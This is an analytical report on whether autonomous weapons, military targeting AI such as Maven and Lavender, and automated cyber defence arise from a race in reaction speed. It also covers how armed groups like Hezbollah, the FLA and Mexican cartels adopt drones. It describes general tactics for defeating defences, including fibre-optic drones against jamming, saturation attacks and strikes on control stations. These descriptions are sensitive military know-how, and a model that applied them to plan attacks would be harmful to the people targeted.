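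The V2U is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon in this war. Bondar bases this judgement on wreckage that Ukrainian specialists examined. V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment, only sensors and a computer that could run image-recognition software. Nobody could have steered these later drones or called them back. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems fair.

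The evidence for what the V2U decides in flight is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. V2Us probably still had modems then, so an operator may have been involved. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russia had used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 and was ahead of Ukraine in AI-powered drones, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

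Manufacturers have announced drone capabilities well beyond those seen in combat. Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted a combat aircraft that would command a swarm of ten smaller drones, but Bondar found no evidence of such a swarm being used in battle. The maker of the Lancet attack drone credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had steered it all the way to the target. Kostiuk and colleagues found Ukrainian units flying small swarms of three to eight drones. They also found frontline soldiers who doubted that larger swarms could maintain communications under jamming.

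Reports on the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, seem to conflict. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* (2026) dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. In September 2026, Beskrestnov still said it was "a question of time" before Shaheds used neural networks to identify targets. Both may be right, because the 2025 drone also had a radio control system, so a person could have chosen its target.

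### Interceptors and faster drones

Defence against Shaheds fits the speed explanation better. Ukraine at first relied on machine guns, jamming and occasional missiles. In August 2025 it began to deploy human-piloted interceptor drones widely. SkyFall, a large manufacturer, says its interceptors have made AI-assisted strikes since November 2025. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) counts dozens of these strikes among thousands of interceptions overall.

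In a test Varenikova watched, the software spotted a replica Shahed drone long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer, ordered the interceptor to follow the target, let go of the controls, and pressed a button for the final attack. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that another company, MaXon, automated 95% of the process. But an operator still selects the target and authorises the engagement before MaXon's system takes over, so the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack. SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that would launch automatically once radar detects an attack.

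Fedorov also said that Ukraine had intercepted nearly 90% of attacking drones in the winter of 2025–26, according to RazomUA's *27,000 drones in winter — and 90% shot down* (2026). If SkyFall's experience is typical, people did most of the aiming and AI guidance contributed very little.

Russia has responded by sending faster drones. In August 2026 the Ukrainian air force said that jet-powered models made up as much as two-thirds of the drones in some attacks, though propeller models remained more common overall (Rozouvan, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, 2026). Faster drones leave defenders less time to decide whether to fire. In a hypothetical case, a radar detects a drone 30 km away, and the defence needs 30 seconds to form a track and 240 seconds for the interceptor to reach it. If the drone flies at 50 m/s, the crew has 330 seconds to decide, which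 is comfortable. At 100 m/s it has only 30 seconds, which makes automatic launch attractive.

Even for interceptors, speed is only part of the reason to automate. SkyFall says it can make 50,000 interceptors a month but finds it harder to train enough skilled pilots, each of whom can handle only one mission at a time. Automation might let one pilot supervise several. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, said in April 2026 that Ukraine had to be "faster than the enemy in decision-making", but also that it wanted efficiency and not 100% autonomy (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*).

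### Maven and the war with Iran

An army can also react faster without letting a machine fire. Kostiuk and colleagues credit satellite internet with helping Ukrainian units fire at targets less than five minutes after detecting them. The American military uses the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built largely by the software company Palantir, for the same purpose. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the weapons that could strike them.

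CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the programme to an excess of data. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such tools people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Targeting also meant copying information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. The excess of data and the savings in staff were reasons to automate even if no enemy was doing so.

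Maven's largest test came in the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, described its scale as nearly double that of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Both comparisons can't refer to targets struck in a day, because Cooper's implies that US forces struck several hundred in 2003 without Maven. The tenfold figure more plausibly measures how much a staff of a given size can process.

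The first day is poor evidence of fast target-finding because the forces were working through a long-standing target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The pace then eased, probably because commanders wanted to save missiles that cost $3.5 million each. It picked up again once US aircraft could fly over much of Iran with cheaper bombs. Al-Monitor (2026) gives a later rate of 300 to 500 targets a day. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) reports Central Command's total of 13,000 targets by 9 April, or about 320 a day. For much of the campaign, the supply of weapons and Iran's air defences seem to have limited the pace more than the time needed to choose targets did.

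According to DefenseScoop, Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that, according to the Washington Post's sources, Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the war, so outsiders can't check how much time it saved.

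These accounts also leave out how long officers spent on each approval, which can't be worked out from the totals. A single officer approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty officers working in parallel would have 29 minutes. Some of the checking had presumably taken place before the war. One strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that US investigators found the United States responsible. That finding alone doesn't show whether old data, software or a person's mistake led to the strike.

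### Israeli systems in Gaza

The best-known figure for approval time comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

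If the officer's account is accurate, trust in the system and pressure for more targets explain the 20-second reviews better than the enemy's speed, which explains little. The officer described handling dozens of targets a day. Reviewing fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes 17 minutes, but the officer could have spent eight minutes on each and still finished within seven hours.

Another Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. He was describing a shortage of targets, and Hamas had no automated command system for Israel to outpace.

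### China's plans for faster command

China's government has been fairly open about wanting faster, machine-assisted command. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military described a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would use big data and AI to quickly find weak points in the US military's networks and strike them together. This is close to the speed argument, with the United States as the rival, although the Pentagon is interpreting an opponent's doctrine.

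Chinese purchases are more varied. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The priorities included intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for uncrewed vehicles. Predicting maintenance needs has little to do with reacting faster than American forces. The contracts are now six years old and exclude any that China kept secret.

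*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick at the same centre, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese experts also worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders couldn't trust. Parades and exercises show little about how far the armed forces have got with AI. China displayed uncrewed aircraft and submarines in Beijing in September 2025, but a spectator couldn't see which of them need a person's approval to fire.

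### Why cyber defence is easier to measure

Cyber attacks usually leave more precise evidence of timing than wars do, because computers record the time of almost everything that happens on them. After a break-in, investigators can often establish when the intruder entered, when they moved to a second machine and when an alarm went off. The dates when companies announce software flaws and release patches are also public. However, security firms publish most of the figures, using data from their own customers, and they sell products marketed as speeding up the response.

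Published figures for how soon attackers exploit a security flaw differ widely because they measure different intervals. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that averages the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report from Google Cloud's incident-response business Mandiant, counts from the release of a patch. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) counts from a flaw's publication until the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists it as exploited, which can be some time after the first attack.

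| | Interval | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure to first observed attack | Mean under one day in 2026, under one month in 2025 |
| Google Cloud | Patch to first attack | Mean of about −7 days in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication to CISA's list | Median of 5 days in 2025, down from 8.5; mean of 28.5 |

The mean can be negative even if some attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean is −7 days. When an attack comes before the patch, installing patches faster doesn't help, and defenders can only notice the intruder and limit the damage.

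Cyberattacks have also become faster. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to others, who steal data or lock the victim's files for ransom. Google Cloud reports that this hand-off took 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. The figure measures how quickly the second group gains access, not how quickly it does harm. Still, a defender who once had a working day to handle a minor infection may now face a second, more dangerous group almost immediately. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, found that the fastest intrusions went from initial access to data theft in about 72 minutes, four times faster than a year earlier.

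Not all intruders move quickly. Mandiant found that the median time attackers spent inside a network before discovery rose in 2025, partly because spies prefer to stay hidden. Palo Alto Networks reports that most breaches still succeed through preventable gaps in security. A company that leaves an old account open to anyone with a stolen password needs better basic security more than faster reactions.

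Cyber defenders already let machines act without human approval where delay is harmful and mistakes are easy to undo. Mail filters quarantine suspicious messages, and security software blocks malicious programs as they start. Microsoft sells a service that can automatically disable a compromised account or disconnect an infected computer from the network. In June 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported that its systems had automatically stopped a record flood of traffic aimed at one of its customers. The attack lasted 45 seconds, which left little time for an engineer to respond.

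Permanent changes to important systems more often wait for a person's approval. The Cipher Brief describes AI tools that find a flaw, write a patch and send it to a human reviewer, and argues that this review can ensure defenders lose. That's plausible when an attack is already under way. But a hasty patch can take down a hospital's computers just as an attack could, whereas an administrator can restore a wrongly blocked account in minutes. Military forces have few options as easy to reverse as blocking an account, and they can't undo a missile strike.

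### Which cases fit the speed explanation

These cases differ in how much of the automation is a response to an opponent's speed. Cyber defence is the clearest example, and both criminals and states have driven it. With eight hours between a break-in and the hand-off to a second gang, a person could approve most countermeasures, and network defenders would have far less reason to automate. Ukraine's interceptors are a partial example. Slower Russian drones would ease the pressure for automatic launch, but Ukraine would still have a reason to automate because it is short of pilots.

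A race in reaction speed does not explain most of the drone war at the front. Jamming would bring down radio-controlled drones however slowly the enemy made decisions, so both sides would still want fibre-optic control and onboard guidance. Maven and the Israeli targeting systems mainly address too much data, too few analysts and a demand for more targets. Neither Iran nor Hamas had automated its own targeting in a way that forced the adoption of these systems. China's doctrine fits the speed explanation well, but the public evidence of what China has bought and fielded is too limited to confirm it.

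However, the reason a weapon was automated may matter little to an opponent. Russia seems to have removed the V2U's modem to defeat jamming, but the weapon can now attack without waiting for anyone, and nobody can stop it after launch. Ukraine has to defend against it just as if Russia had built it for speed. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to accelerate military AI competition among the great powers by demonstrating and spreading such capabilities. A race in speed can therefore begin with weapons that were automated for other reasons.

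## How armed groups adapt to automated opponents

Russian engineers could remove a drone's modem because they had software to steer it without one. Few armed groups have such software, but many face opponents with jammers, missile defences and drones of their own. They adapt by copying the technology, usually in a cheaper form, or by finding a way to make the opponent's version fail. Some weapons combine both approaches, such as the fibre-optic drone that Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed movement in Lebanon, copied from the war in Ukraine. Israel's jammers have no effect on it.

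### Drones from sponsors and from shops

Hezbollah got its first drones from a state. In November 2004 it flew one over northern Israel. The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis* counts that flight as the first known military use of a drone by a non-state group. A Lebanese businessman told American diplomats that Iran had supplied three of them. One crashed after its first flight, and another needed an Iranian technician because Hezbollah couldn't repair it.

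Iran later taught its allies to build drones as well as fly them. The Century Foundation calls this process a capability ladder, in which Iran courts a group, trains and arms it, and eventually shows it how to make weapons from commercial parts. The Houthis in Yemen, who moved far up this ladder, were fighting their government with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades in 2004. By 2024 they had launched more than a thousand drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea and at targets in Israel, some of them 2,600 km away. By then they could also repair their own drones.

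The Islamic State had no such sponsor and bought its drones commercially. In 2014 it was using quadcopters to scout and film enemy positions in Iraq and Syria, and it soon rigged them to drop grenades and mortar shells. It standardised the munitions, bought parts through front companies, and then publicised the method in its propaganda. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) finds that most African armed groups began with scouting and filming and turned to attacks later. At least 31 African countries have acquired drones, and an analyst cited in the paper thinks governments' drones may have pushed the groups to adopt the technology.

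Hezbollah now relies on cheap drones too. The fibre-optic models it has flown against Israeli troops since March 2026 cost an estimated $300 to $400 each, according to Defense News' *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026). Hezbollah appears to make them locally with 3D printers and civilian electronics. Local production suited the group because it had lost its supply line through Syria when the Assad regime fell.

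### How the skills spread

Quadcopters are easy to buy, but hitting a target with one takes practice, and trainers and defectors have spread much of the skill from group to group. Dass cites a United Nations report that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad basin in late 2024 to help the group's local affiliate, ISWAP, assemble and use drones. ISWAP made its first armed drone attack that December.

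The jihadist group JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, first dropped bombs from a drone in September 2023. Its drone activity increased after mid-2024, when it was joined by a colonel linked to the drone operations of the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali.

Ukraine may have helped the FLA, whose enemies include Russian troops. Dass treats this as an allegation, while the Egmont Institute (2026) states as fact that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters to use fibre-optic drones. Reports that Mexican cartel members joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone flying are also unproven. Kempkey and colleagues note that cartel drone attacks were growing before those reports appeared.

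### Mexican cartels

About ten years ago Mexican cartels used drones mainly to smuggle drugs. They began dropping explosives from them about five years ago, according to Fortune's *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026). The Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) has a specialist drone unit, the Operadores Droneros. Jeremy McDermott of InSight Crime, which investigates organised crime, says in Infobae's *CJNG perfecciona ataques con drones y los extiende a cinco estados* (2026) that the cartel adapts commercial drones and doesn't build its own. Smaller groups have also started using drones.

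Estimates of how often the cartels carry out drone attacks differ widely. Kempkey and colleagues count 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. But Latin Times' *Jalisco Cartel Resumes Attacks in Mexico By Deploying Explosive Drones Against Communities* cites a study that found only 35 in all of 2023 and 77 in 2024. A Towson University study, covered in Expansión Política's *Cerca de 220 incidentes con drones del crimen organizado en cinco años* (2026), counts about 220 incidents from 2021 to 2025 and attributes 19% of them to the CJNG. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) uses military and independent records to count more than 1,000 explosive attacks since 2020. It also reports 77 deaths in 221 incidents from 2021 to 2025.

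Different definitions and sources presumably explain most of the gap, so no single figure is very reliable. The conflict monitor ACLED is more useful for trends because it uses the same method across countries. Infobae's *Drones del narco atacaron en 17 estados de México* (2026) reports that ACLED's count for Mexico was highest in 2024. Growth has since been faster elsewhere. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). CNN reports that ACLED has counted about 670 armed-drone events across Latin America since 2018, more than 72% of them since January 2025.

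The Mexican attacks are good evidence of copying but poor evidence of adaptation to automated opponents. Colombian groups mostly attack the security forces, while Infobae reports that Mexican groups mainly attack communities in disputed territory, which have no automated defences. However, Henry Ziemer, an analyst in Washington, told Latin Times that the cartels were buying jammers to protect themselves from their rivals.

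### Remote control and so-called swarms

There is no good public evidence that any armed group has fielded an autonomous weapon. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread between conflicts so far, but AI knowledge has not. The long-range drones of the Houthis and Hezbollah may fly for hours without a pilot, but people typically choose the target and enter its coordinates before launch.

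The claim that comes closest to describing autonomy is about Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). The Egmont Institute cites a February 2026 United Nations report that offline AI tools were helping the group's drones evade detection and jamming. These tools could be onboard guidance of the kind common in Ukraine or software that helps someone plan a route, neither of which would let a drone choose its own target.

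Reports of "swarms" can also mislead. *AI-enabled purple teaming for counter-drone security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) uses the word for any large coordinated launch, while acknowledging that NATO's definition requires the drones to be autonomous and to communicate with each other in flight. In the largest attack it describes, 18 pilots flew about 25 drones. A swarm that met NATO's definition would need far fewer people.

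### Giving the jammers nothing to jam

The FLA first used fibre-optic drones in July 2025. The Counter Extremism Project's *Sahel Monitoring July 2025* (2025) notes that Russia had recently supplied Mali with vehicles designed to jam radio-controlled drones. The timing suggests that the FLA was responding directly to these vehicles, although it could have copied the idea from Ukraine anyway.

Hezbollah has used the same technology against Israel, a much stronger opponent. By late June 2026 its drones had killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers, a third of Israel's fatalities in Lebanon since March, according to *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat* (Diamond, 2026). A Hezbollah video shows a drone striking a battery of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. Israeli officials believe Hezbollah turned to these drones because Israel had become better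 at stopping its rockets, missiles and larger drones (SAN's *Hezbollah’s new drone tactic exposes a new battlefield threat for Israel*).

The cable also hides the drone and its pilot. Defenders can detect a radio-controlled drone by its transmissions, but a fibre-optic one has no electronic signature, so they can neither detect it electronically nor trace its launch site, as an Israeli researcher explains in *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection* by Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann (2026). Diamond reports that soldiers mostly learn of an attack when they hear the drone.

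Even a slow weapon leaves little time to respond if it is detected late, and Hezbollah has reduced its opponent's response time this way without making its weapons faster. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes three minutes to cover 5 km, the distance at which good acoustic sensors might detect it. A soldier who first hears it at 200 metres has seven seconds.

Israel first responded with shotguns for its troops and hundreds of thousands of square metres of netting. By August it had tested more than 100 countermeasures without ending the threat, although the pace of attacks had declined (Crissy, 2026, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops*). The drones' cables are a weakness. SAN notes that strong wind or crowded airspace can tangle them, and Defense News notes that a clumsy pilot can easily damage them.

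### Blinding the Gaza barrier

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked the sensors and communications of Israel's automated barrier around Gaza. The barrier, completed two years earlier, was about 65 km long and had cameras, radars, underground sensors and tower-mounted machine guns. Soldiers watched screens and fired the guns from control rooms. This let a few people guard a long border, as long as the cameras and communications worked.

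Hamas began by flying small commercial drones at the observation towers, cameras, guns and communications equipment. The operators lost much of their view of the border and their ability to fire. Hamas also launched thousands of rockets that morning to saturate Israel's missile defences, and its fighters broke through the fence in dozens of places.

The defeated guns were remotely controlled, not autonomous. An autonomous gun might have kept firing after its communications failed, but not after a bomb had destroyed it or its sensors. The drones were only one cause of the disaster. Israeli commanders had also dismissed warnings of an attack and had few troops nearby to respond once the barrier failed.

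Hezbollah exploited a similar weakness in 1997, when it reportedly intercepted unencrypted video from Israeli surveillance drones and used it to ambush a naval commando unit, killing 12 Israelis. Hezbollah had no armed drones at the time and needed only a receiver to pick up the video.

### Control stations, decoys and concealment

The FLA has attacked the ground stations from which crews fly Mali's Turkish-made TB2 drones. These stations are much easier to hit than a drone at high altitude. On 5 September 2025 an FLA drone carrying an anti-tank warhead struck a control centre near Tessalit, though pro-government sources dispute the damage. In October another drone reached control equipment at Kidal, where the only visible protection was a fence. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM seized parts of Kidal and temporarily captured an intact control station. Lyammouri and Milnes think the earlier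 strikes may have been tests for that operation.

Decoys are an older and cheaper way to adapt. In 2013, reporters in Timbuktu found that al-Qaeda fighters had left behind a sheet of 22 tips for avoiding drones. The tips included radio silence, hiding under thick trees, and placing dolls and statues outside false ditches to simulate a gathering. In 2016, Iraqi troops advancing on Mosul found wooden tanks and bearded mannequins that the Islamic State had built to attract air strikes. Image-recognition software might be better or worse than a hurried analyst at spotting a wooden tank, depending on its training.

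Avoiding electronic signatures can expose an armed group to other kinds of attack. Hezbollah told its fighters to give up mobile phones, which Israel could track, and many of them carried pagers instead. Israeli intelligence had infiltrated the supply chain and hidden explosives in the pagers, thousands of which exploded in September 2024.

Hiding among civilians mainly makes an attack harder to justify, and may not prevent detection at all. It can force the opponent to take time over a decision that software can't settle, but it offers little protection if the opponent is willing to strike anyway. In August 2026 Israel killed a Hezbollah battalion commander in what it called a command post. The Israeli military said his family was inside and accused him of using them as human shields (Crissy). That account comes from the side that carried out the strike and had reason to justify it.

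### What the Sahel records contain

Lyammouri and Milnes collected the most detailed data on armed groups' drones, covering 245 incidents in seven countries in and around the Sahel between September 2023 and July 2026. The incidents involve JNIM, the FLA, ISWAP and the Islamic State's Sahel branch, and 69% were attacks on fixed sites such as bases and militia camps.

Defenders used dedicated counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 cases, or 4%. In another 18, they used small arms or aircraft against the drones, and only five of those attempts led to a confirmed shootdown. Even when the Islamic State attacked the main air base in Niamey, Niger's capital, in January 2026, no counter-drone system is known to have engaged its drones. Sources disagree on whether those drones dropped explosives or only guided the attackers on the ground.

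The groups are learning from each other faster. The FLA's predecessor carried out its first drone strike about ten months after JNIM's. Lyammouri and Milnes found that the lag between one group adopting a capability and another following has since narrowed to as little as two months.

The most ambitious attack in the records took place at Gao, in Mali, on 11 March 2026. The FLA claimed to have sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at the airport. A Russian Tor missile system reportedly shot down 12 drones, most of the first wave, but failed against the second, which carried fragmentation shells. Satellite images from the next day show no major damage, and the Malian army reported none. Fragmentation shells can injure people without leaving damage that satellites can detect, so the attack may still have done harm, but nothing confirms that it did much.

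These records depend on public reporting and on footage that the groups release themselves, and a drone that a jammer brings down in the desert may never appear in either. The ten engagements could therefore understate how often defences were used and how well they worked. Counts of attacks also differ, as they do in Mexico. Africa Defense Forum reports nearly 60 across all of Africa in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Lyammouri and Milnes's 245 incidents in under three years unless they count more broadly or 2026 was exceptionally busy.

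Armies across the Sahel have few counter-drone systems, so armed groups there have learned mostly by attacking undefended targets. Only a few cases, including Gao and the FLA's use of fibre-optic drones, offer evidence of how these groups would cope with an opponent that had automated its defences.

### What the simulation adds

Lyammouri and Milnes built a simulation to estimate how better defences would perform. It uses 386 variables, such as dust, operator skill and the number of drones, and replays a year of attacks 10,000 times for each combination of site, threat and equipment. All the figures below are projections from this simulation, not data from real engagements.

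In the simulation, an integrated defence with radar, jamming and interceptors stops about 90% of standard drones but only 51% of fibre-optic ones. Fibre-optic drones currently make up less than 2% of attacks. At a 2% share, with all other drones standard, about 11% of drones would get through. If the groups raised that share to half, about 30% would get through, even if the drones were no faster or more autonomous.

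Armed groups can also overwhelm the same defence by launching more drones than it can intercept. The simulated site has six interceptors ready, so an attack on the scale claimed at Gao would leave at least 19 drones for jammers or other means to stop. Groups can also combine drones with ground fighters. These combined attacks make up 16% of attacks on bases but cause 65% of the expected casualties, because counter-drone equipment doesn't stop fighters on motorcycles.

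Faster reactions matter little in the simulation. The drones typically fly for two to seven minutes before they strike, and the simulated crew needs 30 to 60 seconds to engage. When defences fail, they usually miss with time to spare, so Lyammouri and Milnes advise spending money on improving the chance of a hit before spending it on a faster response. That advice depends on crew timings that they estimated by reasoning, not measurement. It also assumes that someone detects the drone early enough, which Israel has struggled to do in Lebanon.

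The paper describes the whole simulation as illustrative and warns against buying equipment based on its regional figures. The six interceptors are a representative number, and nobody has yet tested how Sahelian dust and heat affect such equipment. The ranking of the defences is more trustworthy than the percentages.

### What holds the groups back

The main constraint on armed groups in the Sahel is probably their supply of drones. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that the groups have between them used every advanced tactic at least once but can't repeat any of them on a large scale. The FLA's footage of the battle for Kidal shows four drone strikes, few for such a large offensive, though the group may not have released everything. An armed group would need its own industry or a state's support to build anything like as many drones as Ukraine does.

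The Century Foundation observes that many armed groups receive foreign help without developing the way Hezbollah and the Houthis have. Those two combined that help with their own expertise and access to commercial suppliers. Iran's allies can now buy engines for long-range drones directly from Chinese manufacturers, which makes them less dependent on Tehran.

Training takes time and uses up drones. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate from Ukrainian training data that the Gao attack required about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones, or about 480 hours and ten drones for each of the 18 pilots. The estimate may be far off, since the FLA's training probably differs from Ukraine's. Pilots are nevertheless becoming more skilled. Among attacks where the two researchers could judge the pilot's skill, the share flown at a basic level fell from 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

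JNIM carries out the most drone attacks in the region but has shown no new capability for more than a year. It mostly drops explosives from drones that fly home afterwards. This is a sensible way to keep up frequent attacks with a limited stock, because each drone can be used many times. JNIM also has little reason to buy fibre-optic drones while its opponents have so few jammers. Lyammouri and Milnes expect it could acquire them within four to twelve months if better defences made them worthwhile. JNIM may also be preparing new capabilities already, since groups do so for months before anyone sees the results.

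Some groups hold back weapons they have. When Mexican forces moved against CJNG leader Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes in February 2026, the cartel resisted but apparently decided not to use its drones. Ziemer takes this as a sign that the cartels are trying to control escalation, according to Uno TV's *México registra 220 incidentes con drones del crimen organizado*. He has so far seen no evidence that they are willing to attack targets in the United States with drones, and he thinks such an attack would provoke a ferocious response.

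## Whether armed groups push states into the same race

An armed group can fight an automated army for years without automating anything itself. Altmann and Sauer warn that fighting could escalate if two autonomous forces operate close together and each treats a sudden movement by the other as an attack. But they write that these mechanisms "would not take effect" against adversaries without autonomous weapons.

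Much of what armed groups do supports this exception. Hamas bombed the cameras and guns on the Gaza barrier, and JNIM saves its drones by flying them home after an attack. Neither tactic required reacting faster than the opponent. A group that chooses when and where to attack seldom has to respond to a threat within seconds, and it has no automated system that a false alarm could trigger into attacking. In the two-player game, a state automates partly because its rival might, and a group that can't automate doesn't give it that reason.

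The exception covers only escalation between machines, though. Altmann and Sauer also argue that uncrewed weapons lower the political risk of using force because fewer soldiers are in danger, and this presumably matters most against weak opponents. The exception would also no longer hold if armed groups acquired autonomous weapons. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer expected a "quick and dirty" version to be good enough for terrorists, but no group is known to have fielded one.

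### Slow opponents with fast or numerous weapons

A defender's time to decide depends on the speed of the incoming weapon, not on how quickly the enemy makes decisions. The Houthis may take days to plan an attack, but they fire ballistic missiles at ships. The commander of USS Carney, an American destroyer that fought them in the Red Sea, said that many engagements lasted 9 to 20 seconds. The crew needed automation as much as if a navy had fired the missiles. However, few groups have a sponsor that supplies such weapons.

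Cheap drones put similar pressure on defenders, and far more groups can afford them. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's missile defence command, said he wanted systems that identify a threat and select the right weapon by themselves (Defense One, *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, 2025). He expected drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences. But the article's main examples are two states, Iran and Russia, and Gainey thought adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than autonomy.

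An article in The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised machine fire under rules that people set in advance. That argument applies whether a state or an armed group launched the drones, as does the Pentagon's waiver for automated defences against saturation attacks.

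### Twenty-five drones and one crew

Suppose a base's radar detects drones 3 km away, flying at 30 m/s, so they arrive in 100 seconds. If one crew needs 15 seconds to identify each drone and order a shot, it can deal with only six in that time. By sending 25 together, an armed group would leave the crew four seconds for each, without needing fast drones or AI.

Instead of automating, the base could detect the drones at 11.25 km, which would give its crew the 375 seconds it needs for 25 decisions. It could also have five crews make the decisions in parallel. Or a commander could approve firing at the whole wave with a single order, which is quick, but no one would check each object.

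Faster decisions help only if the base has something to fire. Lyammouri and Milnes give their simulated base six interceptors, or twelve if it has the best equipment. The table shows how many of the 25 drones the base would stop if every interceptor hit its target and the base had no other defences.

| Interceptors ready | One crew, 15 seconds per drone | Automated, 4 seconds per drone |
|---|---|---|
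| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 25 | 6 | 25 |

With six interceptors, 19 drones get through whether or not the base automates, though software might help by choosing the six most dangerous drones to stop. With 25 interceptors, 19 drones get through only because the crew is too slow. A state that keeps buying interceptors will therefore eventually find that human approval is the bottleneck, while a poorly stocked base should buy more interceptors before it automates.

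High-powered microwave weapons could ease the pressure, because one sweep can disable several drones, leaving the crew fewer decisions to make. But their range is short. If the weapon reaches 1 km, the drones cross that distance in 33 seconds, enough time for two 15-second decisions.

Attacks on this scale are still rare. Most of the attacks that Lyammouri and Milnes collected involved one to three drones, and even three would leave the crew 33 seconds for each. Swarms make up about 1% of the attacks in their simulation, which they modelled on the claimed attack at Gao.

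American soldiers in the Middle East wanted more automation after much smaller attacks. From October 2023, Iran-backed militias sent drones against their bases, often only one or two at a time, according to *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. One brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones aimed at the eight bases it protected. Its crews had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone, and sometimes had to make as many as 14 menu choices and clicks before they could fire. The largest attack consisted of five drones arriving 15 minutes apart, too few to saturate the defenses. Crews were short of time because their radars had a short range and their software was clumsy.

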